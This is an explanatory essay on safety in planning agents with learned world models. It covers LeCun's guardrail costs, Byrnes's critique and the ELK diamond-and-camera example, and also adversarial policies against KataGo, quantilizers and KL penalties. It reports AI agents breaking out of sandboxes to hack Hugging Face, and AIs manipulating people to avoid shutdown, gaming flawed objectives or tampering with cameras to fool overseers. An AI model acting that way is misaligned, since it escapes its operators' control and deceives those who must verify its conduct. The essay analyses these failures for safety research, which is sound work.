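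Video models usually refine each prediction over a series of steps. Using fewer steps saves time, but it can make even the rankings wrong. With only two steps, some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on real robots.

These results are not a controlled comparison with Tian and colleagues' experiments, because the models and tasks differ. A model that shows failed grasps as successes can still rank six independently trained policies correctly, as long as it overestimates their success rates by similar amounts. But a planner that searches thousands of action sequences in the same model would favour the failed grasps that the model shows as successes.

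## Objective-driven AI and the scoring of predicted futures

DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel all score a plan by how close its predicted end state is to an image of the goal. Yann LeCun presents them as steps towards *objective-driven AI*, a design in which the score also includes fixed safety terms. He argues that such agents would be controllable by construction. That would be true only if both the predictions and the rule that scores them were good.

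### The 2022 design

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) divides an agent into six modules, including a world model and an *actor*, which does the planning. Perception estimates the current state from sensor data, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the design because he does not specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals.

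The sixth module, the cost, gives each state a number called its *energy*, which the agent tries to keep low. The energy has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The *intrinsic cost* IC is fixed. Designers write it, and neither learning nor outside interference is supposed to change it. For a robot, it might rise with excessive force, a low battery or a nearby fire. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour. LeCun suggests further terms that would make the robot curious, or make people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. The *trainable critic* TC is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Both parts are weighted sums of smaller terms, and the configurator sets the weights:

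IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)  and  TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module sums C over those states. The actor then changes the actions to lower the total. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the actor can use gradient-based planning, but he also allows tree search and other methods. Like the latent-space planners, the agent replans after every action or every few. Because planning is slow, the agent can also train a policy to imitate the planner's choices and later act from the policy alone.

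The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails only in passing. They have a box of their own in LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, which define them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost there measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, while the guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted trajectory. The planner therefore looks for the actions that minimise

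C_task(ŝ_T) + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ Gₖ(ŝₜ)

where ŝₜ is the predicted state at step t, each Gₖ is a guardrail cost and wₖ is its weight. For the delivery robot, the task cost could be the remaining distance to the ward, and one guardrail could charge for every predicted step within half a metre of a patient.

### LeCun's case for safety by design

LeCun contrasts his design with large language models, which developers teach to behave well by training them on examples of good and bad answers. He objects that examples cannot cover every prompt. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a long tail of questions on which a seemingly smart model suddenly produces nonsense. An objective-driven agent would choose its actions by minimising its objective, so a guardrail in that objective would also count in situations no training example covered. Keeping the intrinsic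 cost fixed is meant to stop the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour as it learns. LeCun calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase that also occurs in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he compared the risk to that of flying, which engineers and regulators have made small.

LeCun has kept this view since leaving Meta. His company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He told the audience at Brown that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". The slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), again add guardrail costs to the task cost and describe search with a world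 model as the way AMI Labs' agents work. AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

In October 2026, Forlini asked Yann LeCun about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). LeCun replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained them. He may be right about the sandboxes, but an objective-driven agent also pursues the objective it is given. It would have broken in too if that served the task and no guardrail cost penalized breaking into computers.

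Part of LeCun's argument holds up, because a planner that minimises a sum cannot skip any of its terms, and people can read a short, hand-written term. An early reader, in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, expected the separate, hard-wired cost module to make the agent much easier to interpret, but considered how to specify the costs a big open question. The three latent-space planners do not help answer that question, because their objective has no guardrail term.

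### Penalties, constraints and weights

AMI Labs' phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests a limit the planner may not cross. A penalty added to the planner's total score is weaker, because the planner can accept the penalty if it gains enough on the task. Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 penalty point for each minute of delay and 5 for squeezing past a patient. It will then squeeze past whenever doing so saves more than five minutes.

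Wang and colleagues recommend keeping reward, safety cost and constraint apart. The planner then maximises the expected return J_r while holding the expected safety cost J_c within a budget d:

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

No saving of time can now justify a risk above d. But on a crowded ward every candidate plan may exceed d, so the robot also needs a rule for that case. Wang and colleagues ask evaluators to report that rule. Designers could instead imitate a constraint by giving the guardrail a very large weight, but then even a tiny predicted chance of contact would outweigh the delivery, and the robot might never leave the pharmacy.

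The weights are a weak point for another reason. In the 2022 design, the functions ICᵢ never change, but the configurator sets their weights uᵢ, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun noticed a version of this problem and warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost, which includes the safety guardrail terms, could make the agent's basic drives hard to control. He therefore suggests adjusting only the weights of the intrinsic cost and leaving more flexible adjustments to the critic. Changing a weight can still switch a guardrail off, so designers would have to fix the guardrails' weights as well.

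### Wrong predictions and wrong scores

A guardrail cost can mislead the planner in two ways. Let G(ŝ) be the cost computed on the predicted state, and let H(s) be the harm, as people would judge it, in the state that really follows. The error splits into two parts:

G(ŝ) − H(s) = [G(ŝ) − G(s)] + [G(s) − H(s)]

An unsafe action can pass the guardrail because the prediction is wrong or because the score is wrong. If the world model loses track of a patient behind a curtain, it predicts a clear path, and the guardrail correctly assigns no penalty to the predicted path. If the guardrail penalizes only collisions, it gives a perfect score to a robot that brakes so hard it spills the medicine, even when the world model predicts the spill. Wang and colleagues list excessive force, spills, drops, getting too close and unsafe movement around people among the harms that a collision-only penalty may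 omit.

Latent states make errors likely in both the predicted trajectory and the estimate of its danger. Designers cannot directly write "within half a metre of a patient" as a formula over thousands of unlabelled numbers, so they usually train a second network to estimate the danger from those numbers. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which does this for robots that plan from images, warns that the resulting safety values reflect errors in both the predicted trajectory and the second network's estimate. A favourable value alone therefore does not establish that the robot will respect the constraint.

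The planner's search makes such errors matter more than their average rate suggests. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans pass dangerously close to a patient, all of them faster than any safe plan, and the guardrail has a 1 percent chance of missing the danger in each. The planner picks the fastest plan that looks safe, so one miss is enough to make it choose a dangerous plan. If the misses are independent, about ten dangerous plans will look safe, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99 percent. If the misses always occur together, because the model either detects the patient or doesn't, that chance is only 1 percent. For real plans, it is probably between the two.

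LeCun's design allows for uncertain predictions by using extra *latent variables* to represent what the agent doesn't know, such as whether a trolley is in the corridor. The planner can try several values for these variables and choose the plan that does best on average or in the worst case. This protects against outcomes that are plausible under the model. But if the model has no variable for a wet floor, every predicted case, including the worst, will have a dry floor.

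In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun adds that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are, mainly so that they can learn. An agent that is unsure what an action will do should try it, observe the result and correct its model, much as babies drop toys from a highchair. A robot among patients would then seek out the situations in which guardrail costs are least reliable, unless another guardrail term prevented this.

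Some evidence on how much prediction helps comes from language-model agents. Several groups have built guardrails that use a world model to forecast the result of an agent's next action before allowing it. The guardrails block or revise actions rather than adding to a cost that the agent minimises, but they depend on the same kinds of judgement. *SafePred* (2026) reports clear safety improvements for agents that operate computers. Its failed cases showed that the guardrail was limited by the quality of its reasoning and of the safety policy it was given, which correspond roughly to the two brackets. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied across models and environments, and the strictest use of predictions could reduce the number of tasks completed and cost much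 more to run.

### What the fixed costs leave to the critic

A guardrail cost applies only to the states predicted within a rollout. Suppose the delivery robot parks in front of a fire door to save time. If the rollout covers the next minute, no predicted state contains any harm, because the harm would come only if there were a fire that night. In LeCun's design, the critic has to anticipate costs like this one, so protection against distant harms depends on a learned network.

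The critic learns from the memory, which stores triplets of a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. It retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost at some later time, and adjusts itself to reduce the error

‖ IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ) ‖²

The stored states can be real or predicted by the world model during planning. If the model wrongly predicts that blocking doors is harmless, the critic can learn that mistake as though it came from real experience. If the critic trained only on real states, it would have too little data about fires, because hospitals rarely have them.

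In its fast mode, the agent chooses actions with a policy that learned to imitate the agent's plans, and it uses neither the world model nor the cost. The guardrails influenced those plans, but nothing checks whether the policy's action in a new situation respects the guardrails. LeCun's claim that an objective-driven agent has to satisfy its guardrails therefore applies, at best, to the slow mode.

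### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gave the most detailed criticism of the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He thinks the architecture could lead to controllable, kind AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost module, a question the 2022 paper covers in a few sentences.

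Byrnes first objects to the terms LeCun does list. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if it stays in operation, acquires resources and keeps others from changing the goal, a tendency called *instrumental convergence*. If the AI is penalized for a low battery and expects that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to manipulate them or find a way to charge without their permission. The terms for pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. Byrnes argues that removing these three terms would not solve the problem, because the AI may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell have the same side effect.

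This objection applies only to an agent that can foresee such things. A delivery robot that plans 15 steps ahead does not predict how the staff might treat it next month. Byrnes has in mind AI that can do scientific research at a human level, and LeCun also expects machines to surpass people eventually.

The second objection is that nobody knows how to write the cost terms that are supposed to make the AI kind. Byrnes says he is guessing at what LeCun intends. He imagines people labelling frames of the AI's video feed for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the AI. The designers train a network to predict these labels, freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost. Such an AI would get an excellent score for strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, so delirious that they thank it constantly. It might also discover that an odd texture in a home-made film makes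 the network give an extremely high score, and then plan to watch that film forever.

The frozen network has to generalise to situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic to plans unlike any the AI has carried out. The AI's search produces these difficult inputs for both networks because it looks for whatever scores well. Later experiments on latent-space planners showed the same effect even when the objective was simply the distance to a goal image, although the errors there were mostly in the predictions.

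### Replies to Byrnes

One reader replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's latent state as its input, not raw video. A film of happy people would then be less likely to be mistaken for real happy people, because the state could represent that they are on a screen. Byrnes agreed that this might help with the first network, but thought it would make labelling harder, since people would have to label states they cannot read. He also pointed out a conflict in the design, because the intrinsic cost must stay fixed while the world model keeps learning, which changes the meaning of its latent states. A number that indicated the distance to the nearest patient last month could mean something else after retraining.

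Further replies suggested training separate networks to translate the latent states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that the cost functions, the translators and people's understanding could keep up. One commenter estimated that the model's upper levels might then have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. Slower learning would make the guardrails more dependable, but it would sacrifice much of the fast adaptation that LeCun wants from a world model.

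LeCun answers such worries more generally. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post from August 2023, quotes him comparing them to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with cars and aircraft, and thinks mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He considers the discussion premature until there is a "semi credible design".

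Byrnes had already argued against leaving the problem for later. If researchers finish the rest of the architecture first, they could publish a recipe for a capable and callous AI before anyone has one for a kind AI. He compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species, where researchers should address whether it will care about people before doing the rest of the work. He accepts that the existence of kind people is decent evidence, but not proof, that a solution exists.

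The two mainly disagree about whether early failures will be small and visible enough to learn from. LeCun's comparison with aircraft seems fair for delivery robots, since designers can work out from a spilled tray which cost term they forgot. The comparison works less well for an AI that has learned to score well while only appearing to behave as intended, because its designers would see nothing to correct.

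### The diamond and the camera

Better predictions would shrink the first bracket in the formula above but not the second. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human intentions, examined this case on its own in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a planner searches for the actions that produce the best-looking video.

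Suppose a thief is on the way and the planner, which scores plans by whether the camera will show a diamond, is comparing two plans. The first locks the doors, which keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.95. The second lets the thief take the diamond but puts a picture of it in front of the camera, which fools the camera with probability 0.99. A predictor that is exactly right about the camera gives the first plan a 95 percent chance of showing a diamond and the second a 99 percent chance, so the planner chooses the picture. Neither a more accurate predictor nor a more thorough search would change its choice.

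An obvious fix is to score whether the diamond is there instead of what the camera shows. The predictor may well contain this information, because tracking the thief, the picture and the diamond helps it forecast the video correctly. Designers could extract the information by training a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer.

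Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers match whenever people are right, including on every correctly labelled example, but differ when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues examined a series of training methods meant to favour the first reporter and described how each could fail. Scientist AI, a proposal for a predictor with no stake in what happens, is partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

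LeCun's guardrails have the same problem. A guardrail cost function that takes latent states as input is a kind of reporter, and if people train it on situations they can label, it may learn to detect what looks dangerous to them rather than what is dangerous. Designers who write specifications as mathematical formulas don't need labels, but they still have to connect the word "diamond" to something in the model.

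The example shows that a perfect predictor is not enough, but it does not show how often planners would find plans that tamper with the camera. The planner has to be able to reach the camera, and tampering has to score at least as well as actually protecting the vault. The delivery robot cannot forge a delivery if a nurse confirms each one in person. Adding cameras to the vault would make tampering harder, but a sufficiently capable planner could defeat those too.

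### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go offers a test in which the predictions are exact. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has the rules built in, so it always correctly predicts what a move does to the board. Its objective, winning, is also the right one. In LeCun's terms, its world model and intrinsic cost are perfect. Only the critic, which evaluates unfinished games, is learned, and it is imperfect. A network trained on KataGo's games against itself suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search like MuZero's uses both.

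The rules don't determine what the opponent will do, and KataGo's search assumes that the opponent plays as KataGo would. This assumption would do no harm if the evaluation were correct, because a position that is won against the best play is won against any play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see inside it. The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then blocked premature passing and trained another attacker, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and failing to protect it from capture. Training this attacker took less than 14 percent of the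 computing power used to train KataGo. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they had not simply become better at Go. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

More search reduced KataGo's losses but did not prevent them. Search is measured in *visits*, the number of simulations per move. The ring attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7 percent at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, the attacker still won 72 percent. In the latent-space experiments, longer search could make plans worse because the planner found more errors in the world model. KataGo's rollouts contain no such errors, so a deeper search can reach the actual capture and correct the evaluation, but apparently it often does so too late to save the stones.

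Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether defences had removed this weakness. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had been starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions with rings of stones. The resulting networks no longer lost to the original attacker, but they lost again once researchers trained the attacker further. Tseng and colleagues also trained their own defender over nine rounds. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and then a new attacker learned to beat the defender.

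| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, premature passing blocked | ring | none | 100% |
| 2022, premature passing blocked | ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | gift | 512 | 91% |
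| May 2024, more such training | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, attacker from last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The "gift" attack was new. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture KataGo needs. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

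The defences helped somewhat. The defender from the nine rounds beat every earlier attacker more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits, and attackers' win rates against the defended networks at high search settings were below the 72 percent of 2022. But the defences worked against known attacks and carried over poorly to variations that look trivial to people. The new attacker in the last row used less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power.

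In these experiments an outside opponent searched for the flaws, whereas a planner working alone can find them only through its own search. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without finding the ring attack. Similarly, a delivery robot with no adversary might run for years without encountering the worst errors in its critic. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a learned score can contain huge errors despite superhuman average performance than that a planner will find those errors on its own.

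Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a transformer to test whether the architecture caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat that version too. They now suspect the training process. A program that trains only against opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that would correct its evaluation.

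## Limiting how far the planner may depart from known behaviour

A planner can exploit a prediction error only if it can choose a plan that the error affects. Designers can therefore keep the planner close to previously observed behaviour, so that the evidence this behaviour provides about the predictor still applies. This restriction sacrifices some of what planning could achieve.

### Quantilizers

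In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed replacing the maximising planner with a *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions people take in the same situation. It ranks those actions by predicted score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to how often people choose it. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a planner that always picks the highest-scoring action people ever take.

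Suppose every action has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or positive and which the designers do not know. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability in D and scales up the rest, so its probability P(a) of choosing an action satisfies

P(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) c(a)

If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand. This limit holds even if the designers never thought of the disaster. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps within this limit on harm. A planner that chose some action a more often than D(a)/q would break the limit if all the hidden harm lay in that action.

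The hidden cost can also be the world model's error, in which case the bound carries trust in the prediction over to the action. The delivery robot's model is wrong by 0.0018 on average over the porters' trips, which engineers can measure from held-back logs. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise that average to at most 0.018. The porters take the corridor on 2 trips in 100, and because the model ranks it first, the quantilizer takes it on 20 in 100. The quantilizer's actual return averages 0.83, which is better than the maximiser's 0.77 but slightly worse than the 0.84 it would get by copying the porters.

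Engineers can get the same bound by drawing 100 plans from D and executing the one with the best predicted score, because this makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under D. The cross-entropy method doesn't guarantee such a bound, because after a few rounds it can favour plans that people would almost never produce.

### What the bound costs

If the predicted scores of people's plans follow a normal distribution, the top 1 percent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1 percent average 3.4. Choosing from the top 0.1 percent instead of the top 1 percent makes the bound ten times weaker but raises the average predicted score by only 0.7 standard deviations.

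Hard tasks are a bigger problem. If only one in a million human plans would solve a task, q has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to solve it reliably. The bound then allows a one-in-a-million disaster to happen every time. Quantilizers suit tasks that people sometimes succeed at, provided they succeed far more often than they cause disasters.

The bound also weakens over repeated choices. Suppose a ward has six fire doors, and porters independently leave a trolley in front of each on one day in ten. They block all six about once in a million days. If parking in front of a door saves the robot time, so that the model ranks it first, a robot that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1 will park in front of every door, every day. Blocking any one door is then ten times as likely as it was with the porters, which is within the bound, but blocking all six is a million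 times as likely.

The designers could instead quantilize the whole day's plan at once, which restores the factor of ten but lowers performance. Suppose a robot makes two choices, people's scores on each are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q is one eighth. Quantilizing the choices separately gives an average score of 0.94 on each but allows 64 times the hidden cost, while quantilizing the pair gives 0.83 and allows 8 times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to long sequences by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward, and finds that computing the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

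Quantilizers also depend on hidden effects being mainly harmful. Suppose porters occasionally find a collapsed patient and call for help, but the robot's score ignores these rescues. A quantilizer that favours fast trips may stop making such rescues while still causing the kinds of accidents that porters cause. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

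Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car meant to reach a finish line was rewarded for being far to the right, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey built each quantilizer by ranking recorded human attempts by the flawed reward and training a network to imitate the top fraction. The quantilizers did better at the real task than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three cases. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These experiments involved flawed rewards rather than flawed world models, but Carey notes that other researchers had independently arrived at the same method for planning with a learned world model.

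### Pessimism about unfamiliar plans

A quantilizer needs a distribution of trusted actions. A second group of methods lets the planner consider any action but lowers the scores of plans that the data do not support. Researchers developed most of these methods for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot correct its model by acting.

The simplest precaution is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a recorded state. By the reasoning behind the safe horizon, a model that misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability at each step misplaces at most 5 percent after five steps. But this guarantee holds only if even the model's worst error stays within the 1 percent limit, and a single unfamiliar action can cause a larger error at the first step.

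Designers can try to detect unfamiliar situations with an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should agree where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are scarce. Their disagreement is meant to reflect what the model has not learned, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from randomness in the world.

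Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let u(s, a) be an estimate of the model's error at each state and action, measured as misplaced probability. The planner maximises the penalised reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Yu and colleagues start from an exact formula for the difference between a policy's predicted and true return. It adds up, over the states that the policy visits in the model's own rollouts, the difference in true value between the next state the model predicts and the one that really follows. If no state is worth more than c, misplacing a share u of the probability changes the expected value by at most c · u. With λ = γc, it follows that for every policy

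true return ≥ penalised return in the model

If u is never smaller than the real error, this holds for every policy at once, so searching longer cannot break it. For the delivery robot, c is 1 because a delivery is worth at most 1. A valid u of 0.09 for the corridor would lower its score from 0.85 to about 0.77, and the planner would choose the courtyard.

Nobody can compute such a u from the data alone, so in practice Yu and colleagues use the spread that the ensemble predicts. Suppose the porters' logs contain ten trips through the corridor. Even if trolleys block it a tenth of the time, there is a 35 percent chance that none of those trips met one. Every network in the ensemble would then learn to predict a clear corridor, and their agreement would make that prediction seem more reliable than it is.

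Applied strictly, the theory also makes the planner very cautious. If an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, then c is 100, and an error of 1 percent reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the whole reward for that step. Designers therefore tune λ by hand. MOPO did better than earlier offline methods on standard benchmarks. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often seems unable to match expert performance even when the data contain it.

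MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It ends a rollout as soon as the uncertainty gets too high, so the model's errors matter only inside the region MOReL treats as known. If the errors there are small, bounds like the simulation lemma apply with that smaller error. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground, which a threshold prevents. Both methods need an uncertainty estimate that is high wherever the model is badly wrong.

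### Uncertainty and risk

Engineers often use the same uncertainty penalty as a safety measure, reasoning that a robot should avoid what it cannot predict. At a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang (2026) reported a test in which this penalty appeared to do harm (*Learning from World Feedback*). A simulated robot with a laser range finder had to cross a ten-metre arena containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner scored 50 candidate sequences of ten actions by how close each ended to the goal. Wang then added one of four risk terms to the score, keeping the model and planner the same. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

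| Weight of the risk term | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Each figure comes from 200 episodes and has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so chance could explain part of the rise from 26 to 34 but not the gap between 34 and 14. At the least, the uncertainty penalty failed to protect the robot, while terms connected to actual obstacles protected it.

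Uncertainty about the next state measures how widely the predictions spread, whereas risk depends on whether any of the likely outcomes is harmful. A robot rolling straight at a wall will very predictably hit it, while a robot on an uneven floor in an empty hall may harmlessly end up a few centimetres to either side of the predicted spot. In Wang's arena, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative, because the model could predict an obstacle well once the range finder had detected it. Uncertainty was highest in open areas with little data, so penalising it pushed the robot into narrow gaps, where small errors cause collisions.

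This does not contradict the guarantee that Yu and colleagues proved. Their bound applies to the return as the objective defines it, and Wang's planner penalised collisions only when the objective included a risk term. A perfect uncertainty penalty would have stopped the planner from overrating its progress towards the goal, but the robot could still have hit things on the way. Of the two errors in a guardrail cost, the penalty addresses wrong predictions, but the error here was a term missing from the objective.

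The obstacle-distance term has an unfair advantage because the simulator defines a collision as a distance that has become too small. It also takes the obstacles' current positions from the sensor and assumes they don't move. The learned predictor better shows what designers could do elsewhere, because it needs only records of which past actions ended in collisions. It scored 0.97 at separating dangerous actions from safe ones on such records, while model uncertainty scored 0.60 and chance is 0.5. Wang recommends testing any warning signal this way before giving it to a planner. Despite the predictor's high score, 14 percent of episodes still ended in a collision.

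Wang limits the claim to robots that see only part of their surroundings and face sharp boundaries between safe and harmful. Uncertainty penalties work better in smoother tasks with everything in view. Uncertainty about the hazard itself can also be useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), a robot estimated its probability of collision and the uncertainty of that estimate. It drove slowly in unfamiliar places and sped up as the uncertainty fell, so its early collisions happened at low speed.

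### Penalties for diverging from a trusted policy

Dreamer 4's designers kept its policy near human play by penalising the KL divergence from an imitating policy, and developers of language models do much the same. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that such a penalty favours. If π₀ is the trusted policy and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

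π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action that the trusted policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its predicted reward. Every other action becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.

A limit on divergence protects much less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its trusted distribution by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. But a planner limited only to a divergence of 4.6 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 38 percent. The quantilizer can raise it only to one in ten thousand, because it limits how much each action's probability can increase, while divergence is an average across actions.

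*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness. Designers rarely have the trusted policy itself, so they penalise divergence from a network trained to predict what trusted people do. Training teaches the network to rarely give a low probability to something those people do, but safety requires it to give almost no probability to what they would never do.

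Suppose porters never wedge open a fire door. A cautious imitator trained on 1,000 days of their behaviour would still assign a probability of about one in a thousand to their doing so tomorrow. A robot that wedges doors open has an infinite divergence from the real porters, but a divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 7, from the imitator. Quantilizers have the same problem when D is a learned prediction. With q = 0.01, the bound would allow this robot to wedge a door open on a tenth of days. Justifying the one-in-a-million figure in the earlier example would take about a million days of observation.

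### Why more data may not help

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal imitator, even a large amount of data hardly solves this. Their imitator gives an initial weight to every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program can express, halving the weight for each extra bit in the program. For every hypothesis about the porters, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until a simple event that has never happened before, such as the opening of a new wing, and from then on predicts the actions that achieve the highest possible score. The variant's program needs only some number Δ of extra bits to describe the event, the objective and a search procedure.

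So far the two hypotheses have made identical predictions, so no data could distinguish them. The imitator must therefore give such variants at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight. Once the wing opens, a planner can switch to a nearly optimal policy for the rest of its lifetime with a total divergence of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the divergence is about 14 in the units used above. The bound does not depend on how many days of observation the imitator has had. More experience helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

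The result matters if the objective is flawed enough that nearly optimal scores are dangerous, and if the planner is capable enough to achieve them. It concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained one copy, playing a teacher, to make the replies of another copy, playing a student, sound positive. The teacher had a fixed allowance of total divergence from the original model for each conversation. With an allowance of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated its empty replies as neutral, which was worth half the maximum score. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which the original model also predicted silence.

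With a total of 10, the teacher managed this only part of the time. A judge model still preferred the original teacher to this one in 85 percent of comparisons, and to the teacher with 20 in 89 percent. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. The experiment does not confirm the whole argument. The theory requires the best-scoring policies to be simple because they score best, and although silence is simple, that is not the reason.

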